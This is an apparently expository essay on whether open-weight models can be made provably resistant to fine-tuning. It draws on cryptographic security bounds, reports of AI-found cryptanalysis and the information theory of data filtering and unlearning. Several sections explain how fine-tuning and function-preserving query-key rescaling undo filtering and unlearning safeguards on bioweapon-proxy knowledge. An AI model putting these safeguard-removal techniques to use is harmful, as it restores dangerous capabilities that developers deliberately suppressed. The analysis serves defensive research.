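A margin of 42 bits sounds comfortable, but part of it may disappear in the security proof. Suppose a reduction turns an attacker with advantage $\varepsilon$ against a scheme into an algorithm that solves the underlying problem with advantage $\varepsilon/L$ in about the same time. If no feasible algorithm can solve the problem with advantage above $\delta$, the proof gives

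$$\varepsilon \le L\,\delta.$$

Cryptographers call the reduction tight if $L$ is close to 1. Otherwise, the scheme's proven security is $\log_2 L$ bits lower than the problem's. For example, Goldwasser and Micali's bit-by-bit argument loses 20 bits of security for a message of about a million bits.

Other reductions lose far more. Some have to run the attacker twice and need both runs to succeed, so an attacker who succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$ yields a solver who succeeds with probability of only about $\varepsilon^2$. If nobody can solve the problem with probability above $2^{-128}$, a proof of this kind excludes only attackers who succeed with probability above about $2^{-64}$. To exclude attackers down to $2^{-128}$, the designer needs a problem that nobody can solve with probability above about $2^{-256}$, which requires longer keys. A loose reduction doesn't imply that an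 attack exists, but users who keep the shorter keys are trusting that nobody will find one that succeeds with probability between $2^{-128}$ and $2^{-64}$.

An attack also takes less work when the attacker is willing to break anyone's key. Suppose $2^{20}$ people each encrypt the same known greeting under their own 128-bit key. An attacker stores all the ciphertexts in a table, encrypts the greeting under one candidate key after another, and looks up each result. Each trial has $2^{20}$ chances to match, so finding the first key takes about $2^{108}$ trials instead of $2^{128}$.

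Finally, attackers can pool their resources. Key search divides perfectly, so four attackers who split the keys between them are as strong as one attacker with four times the computing power. For attackers who can each spend $2^{86}$ operations, these losses add up as follows:

| Situation, each row adding to the one above | Highest success chance the bound allows, 128-bit key | The same, 256-bit key |
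|---|---|---|
| One attacker, one target, tight reduction | $2^{-42}$ | $2^{-170}$ |
| Reduction loses a factor of $2^{20}$ | $2^{-22}$ | $2^{-150}$ |
| $2^{20}$ targets | $2^{-2}$ | $2^{-130}$ |
| Four attackers pool their computing power | 1 | $2^{-128}$ |

With the 128-bit key, the final bound is worthless. With 16 more bytes of key, the same losses hardly matter.

The calculation is different for an open-weight model. Every copy of the file is identical, so there is only one target, but whoever unlocks it has unlocked every copy. Attackers pooling their hardware is a bigger problem for the defender. A locking factor of 1,000 turns a 10 GPU-hour attack into one of 10,000 GPU-hours, which a thousand people with one graphics card each could supply in ten hours if the work divided evenly. One long training run is hard to spread over home computers, but the search for a good learning rate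 is easy to share, because each person can try a different one. If the cost of an operation also halves every two years, falling prices will cancel a factor of 1,000 in twenty years.

### What the weaker guarantee buys

Information-theoretic guarantees don't depend on limits to an attacker's computing power, but they exclude much of what people use cryptography for. With these guarantees, even plain encryption needs a fresh key as long as the message. Against attackers with limited computing power, a 16-byte key is enough to encrypt a whole file of weights, and the same key can protect the next file.

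Public-key encryption cannot be secure against an attacker with unlimited computing time. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the matching private key is meant to be able to decrypt it. The procedure for generating key pairs is also public, so the attacker can run it on every possible random input until it produces the published key and a private key that works. Digital signatures fail for a similar reason. Anyone can check a signature, so the attacker can try every string until one passes.

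Some goals require a compromise between the two kinds of guarantee. In a commitment scheme, a sender fixes a bit now and reveals it later, without being able to change it in between. If the commitment hides the bit perfectly, it must be equally consistent with 0 and 1, so a sender with unlimited time can find a way to open it as either. A designer can therefore protect the sender or the receiver against unlimited attackers, but not both.

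Publishing a model's weights is like publishing a public key, because attackers have the whole object and can search for as long as they like. With unlimited time, attackers who can test for the capability they want could try every possible setting of the weights until one passed. Only the amount of computation this search requires stops them, and a defender's confidence in that amount usually rests on an assumption.

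### Testing the assumptions with AI

The main objection to computational guarantees is that the hardness assumption they rest on may be false. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that the standard definitions already cover attackers who use AI, and that the real concern is whether particular hardness assumptions stay credible as people get better at discovering attacks. A security level in bits reflects only the best attack found so far, and it can fall suddenly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) recounts how SIKE, once a candidate for an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

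Public-key methods are the most exposed to undiscovered attacks. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Green, 2026) explains that they all depend on a handful of problems with convenient mathematical structure, and that too few people have studied those problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Green thinks shared-key ciphers are safer because their designers deliberately make them too messy to analyze.

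#### HAWK and reduced-round AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that it had found with its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, was considering HAWK as a standard, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional direction from a researcher who did not specialize in the field.

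HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. Using it reduces recovering a HAWK-$n$ key to finding a shortest vector in a lattice of $n/2+1$ dimensions, according to the title of an Anthropic paper cited in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). This halves the effective key size, but the attack still takes exponential time.

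For HAWK-256, a small version published as a challenge, the number of operations needed to recover a key fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million, and the attack runs in a few hours. For HAWK-512, a size proposed for real use, Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports that security fell from the 128-bit target to at most 108 bits, and speculatively to 81. An attack would take as many operations as three million training runs of $10^{26}$ operations each at 108 bits, and about a fortieth of one such run at 81 bits.

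Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security but remove most of its appeal, which was efficiency. A NIST notice updated the day after the announcement records HAWK's withdrawal. The attack did not affect other signature candidates or lattice cryptography in general. Green found it particularly worrying that the attack needed no new mathematics, since Mythos had only applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before. Two years without a successful attack were therefore weaker evidence of HAWK's security than they had seemed.

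Anthropic's other July attack concerned AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers study it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos sped up the best attack of its kind on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, a gain of 8 to 10 bits. The attack still needs about $2^{89}$ operations and $2^{105}$ encryptions of messages that the attacker chooses, and it does not break the full ten-round cipher.

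A follow-up result on another cipher, LEA, was more dramatic. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ work. Mythos found one that needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and runs on a desktop computer, though Anthropic was still working out the details when it announced the attack. The standard version of LEA has 24 rounds, so its users are still protected by the 11 extra rounds, which had looked like more than enough. If the designers had stopped at 13 rounds because $2^{86}$ work seemed out of reach, the cipher would now be insecure.

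#### The lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. One contains the quantum attack that Otto reported on the mathematics behind two encryption standards, ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both use structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes them more efficient than unstructured ones. The attack exploits this pattern to solve certain lattice problems, including some versions of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from noisy equations.

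CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the papers in advance, gives the attack's running time. For structured components of degree $n$, and with the number of components fixed, it is

$$n^{O(\log n)}.$$

Such a running time is called quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential, so enlarging the components adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. However, the notation omits a constant in the exponent, which can be decisive. At $n = 256$, the degree that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is only $2^{64}$, while $n^{16\log_2 n}$, which is also quasi-polynomial, is $2^{1024}$.

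CIRG estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer, so the standards have lost no security in practice. The attack also gains its advantage as $n$ grows, but the standards keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, whose theoretical foundations the other papers strengthened.

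The attack did weaken confidence in the future of structured lattices. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and nobody knows whether the improved version will work against the standards. The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and take slightly less than exponential time. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through the attack.

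That judgement matters for widely used encryption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM. Most of that traffic also uses an older algorithm, which keeps it secure against today's computers if ML-KEM fails.

#### The December warnings

On 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not describe any algorithm as broken and left the post-quantum standards unchanged, but it told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to those standards faster. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography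 Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw no immediate threat.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave a little more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered that certain cryptographic methods used online are weaker than people had thought. The problem lies in the mathematics these methods rely on. It doesn't extend to NIST's post-quantum standards and has nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies did not reveal which systems are weaker or by how many bits. But they are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, a change they had planned for several years from now.

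Outsiders have guessed at the rest. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told organisations to assume that the problem concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the methods that secure web traffic and online banking. If Prince is right, the affected assumptions are among the oldest and most studied in public-key cryptography. In July Aumasson was confident that language models would not break any established scheme. That confidence is now much harder to defend for public-key schemes, although a weakness is not yet a break. Aumasson's reasons applied mainly to shared-key ciphers, which nobody has named as affected.

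### When the assumption holds and the scheme fails

A scheme can also fail even if the problem it relies on remains hard. Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to generate and test attacks on published constructions, then judged the evidence by hand. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their stated claims. Each failure was one level above the hardness assumption, in the construction built on it, so an attacker could succeed without solving the hard problem.

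One of the eight was a lattice-based commitment scheme. A sender could open a commitment to any message, so the scheme did not bind senders to their original message. In another case, an instance of degree 63 split into seven instances of degree nine. If solving an instance of degree $d$ took $2^d$ steps, the split would cut the work from about $9 \times 10^{18}$ steps to 3,584.

Naskrecki traced the failures to two recurring mistakes. Sometimes a public operation, such as multiplication by zero, erased or exposed a relationship that the construction needed to hide. In other cases, part of the security argument used a different probability distribution from the one claimed. Two other claims failed because of a flaw in the assumption itself or in the accounting of the resources involved. Three other targets withstood attack but supported narrower guarantees than a reader might expect.

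Others have found similar errors. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, tested language models on 191 code-breaking tasks. Claude Mythos 5 recovered the key of KINDI, a full-strength public-key scheme, by using the scheme's own code to learn how it reacts to altered messages. The attack exposed an apparently unreported mistake in KINDI's published security proof. An efficient attack on another scheme, AIMer, had appeared after the models' training data ended, but none of them reproduced it. Aumasson had language models check the proofs in papers from a leading 2026 cryptography conference. The models found problems in most of them, though a faulty proof can still have a true conclusion.

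These failures matter to any developer who hopes to protect a model with a cryptographic assumption. Even if the assumption is sound, the developer also needs a proof that every successful fine-tuning attack would solve the underlying hard problem. That proof has to cover the actual weights, number formats and training procedures that attackers use, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes in the proof itself.

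### Why released weights are a harder case

Cryptographers plan for broken assumptions. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes cryptography as "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". CIRG therefore recommends systems that let operators replace individual schemes quickly, and hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations. Early warning is valuable in such systems. Anthropic sent its attack to HAWK's designers in June, a month before publication. Anthropic and OpenAI justify searching for weaknesses partly by arguing that it gives defenders time to act.

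The developer of an open-weight model can't use that time to lengthen the keys or change the scheme in copies that people have already downloaded. A developer could combine two locks that depend on different assumptions, but only before release, so a warning that comes later helps only with the next model.

The nearest parallel in cryptography to an open-weight model is a recorded encrypted message. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and changing the key today does not protect a message intercepted last year. A spy has to intercept the message, though, and may never learn which recordings were worth keeping, whereas an open-weight developer gives everyone the file and a description of what the model can do.

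For released weights, the assumption must therefore hold for as long as the model is worth attacking. Suppose, for illustration, that the assumption has a 5% chance of failing each year. The risk is then about 14% over three years and about 40% over ten. The difference between $2^{-68}$ and $2^{-128}$ is irrelevant compared with these risks, and a longer key helps only against attacks that don't break the assumption.

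How long a model stays worth attacking depends on what else is available. Once somebody releases an equally capable model without training resistance, few people will bother to attack the resistant one. If that happens within three years, the developer needs an assumption that holds for three years. The hardest case is a model with rare and dangerous knowledge that later open models leave out, because attackers could still want the old model long after it has become obsolete for other uses.

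## What does removing information from a model guarantee?

An information-theoretic guarantee doesn't depend on a hardness assumption, so it would hold for as long as the released file exists. The obvious way to get one is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, either by never training on it or by erasing it before release. This works perfectly for a random secret, such as a password, but guarantees much less for scientific knowledge.

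### When no amount of training helps

Suppose a company picks a 40-bit access code $S$ uniformly at random and releases a model that has never seen it. An attacker has the weights $W$, some other material $E$, and a source of random numbers $R$. Whatever training they run, it ends in a guess $g(W,E,R)$. If $S$ is independent of $W$, $E$ and $R$ together, then

$$\Pr[g = S] = \sum_s \Pr[g = s]\,\Pr[S = s] = 2^{-40}\sum_s \Pr[g=s] = 2^{-40}.$$

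That is about one in 1.1 trillion. Fine-tuning is one way of computing $g$, so the bound holds for every optimiser, learning rate and budget.

The condition on $E$ matters as much as the condition on $W$. If the attacker can try codes on the company's login page, then $E$ includes answers that depend on $S$, and $2^{40}$ tries are enough to find the code.

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

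$$I(S;W) = H(S) - H(S\mid W).$$

The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ in bits, and $H(S\mid W)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen $W$. The access code starts with 40 bits of uncertainty. If the weights reveal its first 6 bits, 34 remain, so the mutual information is 6 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when $S$ and $W$ are independent.

When mutual information is above zero, it is a poor guide to risk. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, discuss an example that fits our 40-bit code. One leak reveals the whole code if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. Another always reveals the first six digits. The first leak has less mutual information with the code, about 5.2 bits compared with 6, but it lets an attacker guess the code with a probability of at least $1/8$, while the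 second allows only $2^{-34}$.

Issa and colleagues propose a different measure, maximal leakage. A maximal leakage of $\ell$ bits multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing any function of the secret by at most $2^\ell$. The divisible-by-8 leak scores about 37 bits and the six-digit leak scores 6, so the more dangerous leak gets the higher score. A developer who can't remove a secret completely would do better to bound maximal leakage.

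### What the attacker brings

Nobody can work out a randomly generated access code from other information, but knowledge of virology is in papers and textbooks. An attacker who fine-tunes on those puts the missing information into $E$, so the proof above no longer applies, even if the weights contain none of that knowledge.

Some capabilities don't require data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength from the rules alone. Deleting every record of human games would not have prevented this. A deterministic computation can't increase Shannon information, so by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing from training.

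The mutual information between weights and a published fact is also hard to define, because a fixed fact isn't random and so has zero entropy. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the harmful dataset $D_H$ as a random draw from a larger pool of possible documents. If a filter removes all of $D_H$ before training, the weights $\Theta$ are independent of that draw and $I(D_H;\Theta) = 0$. But this only means that the weights don't depend on those particular documents. The model may have learned the same facts from other documents, or enough neighbouring biology to learn them quickly.

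### How well filtering works in practice

The best-known evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test, as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

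They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the test's topics, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

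O'Brien and colleagues called 10,000 steps "not a very large amount", and their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expected attackers to find good training data harder to get than computing power, since building the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000. The filtered models also did well on questions about dangerous material when the prompt included a passage with the answer, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

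Filtering can be more precise than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The factor of 7,000 describes what the model knows at release, not how much training an attack needs. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) fine-tuned a token-filtered, one-billion-parameter model on medical papers. It matched the unfiltered model after 230,000 tokens, about as much text as two novels.

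Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, has done worse. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, attacked several common methods and recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy in every case where the method had left other abilities intact. They concluded that these methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

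This suggests that unlearning should aim to make a model as slow to learn the data as one that never saw it. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) comes close with a design that stores knowledge of a source, such as the Harry Potter books, in a part of the network that the developer can switch off. With that part off, the model relearned the books at nearly the same rate as a model trained without them, whereas ten fine-tuning steps reversed a standard unlearning method. It remains to ask whether a model that never saw the data is necessarily slow to learn it.

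### Zero information and one-step recovery

To turn missing information into a guarantee, we would need a function $B$ that converts the mutual information at release into a minimum hitting time:

$$B(I) \le \tau.$$

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove that no useful $B$ of this kind holds for all models. Their counterexample has a single relevant weight.

Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the correct answer be $Y = X$. The model computes $Z = aX$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is then 0 for every input, so $I(Y;Z) = 0$, and nobody can extract the answer from it with any amount of computing power. The attacker fine-tunes on correct examples. Because $X^2 = 1$, the loss is

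$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(aX - Y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2.$$

The gradient is $a - 1$, which equals $-1$ at release. One update with a learning rate of 1 gives

$$a_1 = 0 - 1\cdot(-1) = 1,$$

and the model is now always right. A single labelled example is enough.

The same example covers data filtering if we add a second weight $v$, which the developer trains on harmless data for some useful task while leaving $a$ at its starting value of 0. The released weights are independent of any harmful dataset, so $I(D_H;\Theta)$ is also zero. The attack still takes one step and doesn't affect the useful task. A bound that holds for all models must therefore satisfy $B(0) \le 1$. This guarantee is worthless because any attack that hasn't already succeeded needs at least one update.

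Recovery is fast because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to start using it. Similarly, a large pretrained model can read technical English and knows general chemistry and biology, so it may need to learn little more to understand a filtered scientific topic.

Unlike the model in the counterexample, some zero-information models don't recover quickly. The model $Z = abX$ outputs nothing useful at either $(a,b) = (0,1)$ or $(0,0)$. From $(0,1)$, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1 fully restores the capability. From $(0,0)$, both gradients are zero, so gradient descent never moves and the hitting time is infinite. This protection is fragile, since an attacker can get training started by adding a little random noise to the weights.

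Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also built a zero-information release on a real language model, Pythia-160M. They froze the model and added a small classifier to sort news articles into four topics. One matrix in the classifier started at zero, so the classifier's internal representation was the same for every article. Multiplying the features fed into that matrix by a scale $s$ did not change the released outputs, but it changed the gradients. At a learning rate of 0.1, the median run reached 70% accuracy after one update with $s = 1$ and after 306 updates with $s = 0.02$. With $s = 0.015$, none of five runs reached 70% within 500 updates.

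Dividing the learning rate by $s^2$ reproduces the fast run exactly, though someone who saw only the $s = 0.015$ runs might think that removing the information had worked. For $s = 0.02$, the attacker needs a learning rate of 250, which looks far too high but is correct for those weights.

### The same function at a different speed

In the Pythia experiment, the scale was part of the construction. Attackers can make similar changes to ordinary models, because many settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Changing from one such setting to another is called a function-preserving reparameterization.

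Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow a particularly simple one. An attention head decides how much one position in the text should influence another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, which the model computes with two weight matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. An attacker can replace them with

$$W_Q' = \alpha W_Q, \qquad W_K' = \frac{W_K}{\alpha}$$

and scale any bias terms in the same way. Every product of a query and a key stays the same, and so does every output of the model.

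The rescaling doesn't change the mutual information between the weights and the harmful data either. Processing the weights can't add information about that data, and the rescaling can't remove any because the attacker can undo it exactly.

But the speed of learning does change. Suppose the file stores $u' = \alpha u$ instead of $u$. Changing $u'$ by a given amount changes $u$ by only $1/\alpha$ as much, so the gradient with respect to $u'$ is smaller by a factor of $\alpha$. Converting the step back into a change in $u$ divides by $\alpha$ again, so each update to $u$ is smaller by a factor of $\alpha^2$.

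In general, if an invertible matrix $A$ maps the old weights to the new ones without changing the loss, gradient descent on the new weights is equivalent to the following update on the old ones:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t), \qquad P = A^{-1}A^{-\top}.$$

The matrix $P$, called a preconditioner, speeds up learning in some directions and slows it in others. For query-key rescaling with $\alpha = 8$, it makes the query updates 64 times smaller and the key updates 64 times larger. This formula holds for plain gradient descent. Most people use optimisers that adapt their step sizes, which need a separate analysis.

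This mathematics was already known in machine learning. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that reparameterization can make the loss around a solution much sharper or flatter without changing the model's predictions. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) sped up gradient descent with parameter changes that leave the loss unchanged. Defenders can use the same kind of change to slow training down, as Rosati, Zeng and colleagues do by increasing the curvature of the loss.

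For a guarantee, reparameterization imposes a ceiling. Suppose $\gamma(\theta)$ is any quantity that stays the same under a family $G$ of such transformations, as mutual information does. A bound that depends only on $\gamma$ gives the same number for every version of the model, so it can't exceed the hitting time of the fastest version:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_{g \in G}\, \tau(T_g(\theta);\mathcal{A}).$$

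Here $T_g(\theta)$ is the transformed model and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack. If one version takes 280 updates and an equivalent one takes 25, no bound based on information alone can guarantee more than 25. This limit may still be high if every version takes many updates, but a defender has to show that separately.

### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tried query-key rescaling on two of the published Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the more strongly filtered one. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and held back another 100 for testing. They used plain gradient descent on small batches, at a fixed learning rate, for 293 updates. Each result below summarises three runs that differed only in the order of the training questions.

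| Model | $\alpha$ | Median updates to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Without rescaling, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would have predicted. With $\alpha = 8$, the filtered model caught up on the training questions. An attacker can do this rescaling in one pass over the query and key weights, without extra data or training. Rescaling the unfiltered model by $1/24$ made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though its knowledge at release hadn't changed.

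Rosati, Carbo and colleagues write that the original tamper-resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization". Their data support a weaker conclusion. They didn't run the unfiltered model at $\alpha = 8$, so they compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model at its default speed. Their own ceiling implies that the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. On the held-back questions, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind, but 100 questions are too few to tell whether a gap that small is real.

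The attacks also differed. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens of scientific text, while this experiment used fewer than 1,200 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark itself. A model can improve on such questions partly by learning the style of the test. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget", which seems right. The experiment shows that a gap in recovery speed between two models isn't by itself evidence of missing information, but it doesn't show that filtering has no effect.

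Rosati, Carbo and colleagues found a larger speed-up in a much smaller model, BERT-Tiny, which has two transformer blocks. They trained it to classify news articles, then scrubbed its ability to tell world news from business news by pushing its representations of both towards its representations of sports and technology articles. Accuracy on the scrubbed pair fell from 91.7% to about 53%, where guessing gives 50%. The scrubbed model took 280 updates to relearn the distinction, but only 25 after rescaling with $\alpha = 32$. Both figures are the best over the same three learning rates, so poor tuning doesn't fully explain the difference, but they made this comparison for only one random seed.

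Developers still have reason to use filtering or unlearning, because either one can slow an attack by raising the loss the attacker starts from or by changing how the model responds to updates. But a guarantee has to include assumptions about the attack's dynamics, because the amount of information in the model at release doesn't determine them.

### Slow recovery with the information still there

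A model can also be slow to recover even though its weights contain all the harmful information. For example, suppose a model with one weight $\theta$, starting at 0, is trained with a learning rate of 0.5 on one harmful example, whose label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and then on ten harmless examples with label 0. The harmful example moves the weight to $0.5Y$, and each harmless one then halves it, so the released weight is about $0.0005\,Y$.

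Anyone can read $Y$ from the sign of that weight, so the model has lost no information. But an attacker who fine-tunes it on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1 still needs 22 updates to cut the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-Y)^2$ to 0.005, as many as for a model that was never trained on the example. If the harmful example had come last in training, 16 updates would have been enough. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove this result in general.

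Glarou and Jaggi found a more useful case. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the topic to suppress. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, but every 50 steps they also trained the model to predict some of the removed documents worse, by moving the weights up the loss gradient instead of down. The weights therefore depend on the removed documents, unlike the weights of a model trained only on filtered data.

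At a billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model, while a model protected only by filtering needed 0.10 million. Exposure to the forbidden data had therefore made the attack take about 20 times as many tokens. This factor grew with model size, from 3 at 113 million parameters. Glarou and Jaggi gave the attacker the best learning rate and schedule they could find for each model, but they didn't try rescaling, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would remain if the attacker used it. They also point out that 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining.

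A developer can therefore build a model that is more resistant than one that never saw the data. Comparing an unlearned model with one that never saw the data is still a good way to check whether the unlearning method removed what it was meant to.

### Information for limited observers

Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so by that measure a message encrypted with a public-key system is no less informative than the original. Could a measure that accounts for the attacker's computational limits give a better guarantee?

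Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one called predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information. They fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the observer can use, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor $f$ takes an input $x$ and assigns a probability $f[x](y)$ to every possible answer $y$. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the average loss of the best predictor in the set:

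$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right].$$

The $\mathcal{V}$-information is how much seeing $X$ reduces this loss:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, it is zero for any $\mathcal{V}$.

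For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent fair coin flips, written as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $Y = X_1X_2$. The two flips determine $Y$, so they have one bit of mutual information with it. But no linear classifier can predict $Y$ from them with lower expected log loss than a 50/50 guess, so for linear classifiers the $\mathcal{V}$-information is zero. If the classifier is given the product of the flips instead, the $\mathcal{V}$-information rises to one bit. So computation can create usable information, which is impossible under Shannon's definition. Decrypting a message also creates usable information for a reader who can't break the cipher.

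For a simple enough $\mathcal{V}$, researchers can also estimate this quantity reliably from samples, which is hard for mutual information with high-dimensional data. That makes it a convenient test of whether unlearning has worked, and Rosati, Carbo and colleagues used it on BERT-Tiny. With logistic classifiers applied to the last layer, scrubbing cut the estimated information about the news category from 0.457 to 0.115 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A network with random weights scored 0.140, so by this measure the scrubbed model contained less information about the category than an untrained one.

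Their speeds of recovery were in the opposite order. The random network hadn't learned the distinction after 1,000 updates. The scrubbed model took 252 updates on average over three runs, and the rescaled version took 25 in a single run. $\mathcal{V}$-information measures what a fixed set of predictors can read from the model as released. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a low score at release doesn't guarantee that recovery will take any minimum number of updates.

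$\mathcal{V}$-information doesn't bound an attacker's chance of guessing correctly either. It is an average, so it can be low despite a small chance of complete disclosure, as mutual information was for the 40-bit code. It also doesn't cover attackers whose methods lie outside $\mathcal{V}$. A developer could widen $\mathcal{V}$ to include every polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody could compute the resulting score, because that would require finding the best efficient algorithm for the task.

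Finzi and colleagues divide data into structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and a remainder that looks random to that observer. They call the learnable part epiplexity, and estimate it roughly from the area between a model's training-loss curve and its final loss. Epiplexity could help a developer judge which documents teach a model the most. But it measures what a learner extracts from the data with a given amount of computing power, and a determined attacker may have more.

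None of these measures accounts for how hard it is to find a better predictor by fine-tuning. In the one-weight example, if $\mathcal{V}$ contains only predictors that ignore the input, as the released model does, $X$ has no usable information about $Y$. If $\mathcal{V}$ also contains the predictor that copies its input, $X$ has one bit of usable information about $Y$. One step of fine-tuning turns the released model into that copying predictor. To get a guarantee, a defender has to ensure that finding the better predictor takes more examples or more computing time than the attacker has.

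## When is learning itself computationally hard?

Learning is computationally hard when the available examples determine the answer but no feasible algorithm can find it. If an unwanted capability were hard to learn in this sense, attackers could have all the training data they needed and still fail to train a model to acquire it.

Ciphers provide a simple example. Let $f_k$ be a function that turns a 128-bit input into a single bit, using a secret 128-bit key $k$. Suppose a learner sees 1,000 random inputs with their outputs. A key whose function is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits all 1,000 examples with probability at most $0.9^{1000}$. There are $2^{128}$ keys, so the chance that any such key fits is at most

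$$2^{128}\times 0.9^{1000} \approx 6\times 10^{-8}.$$

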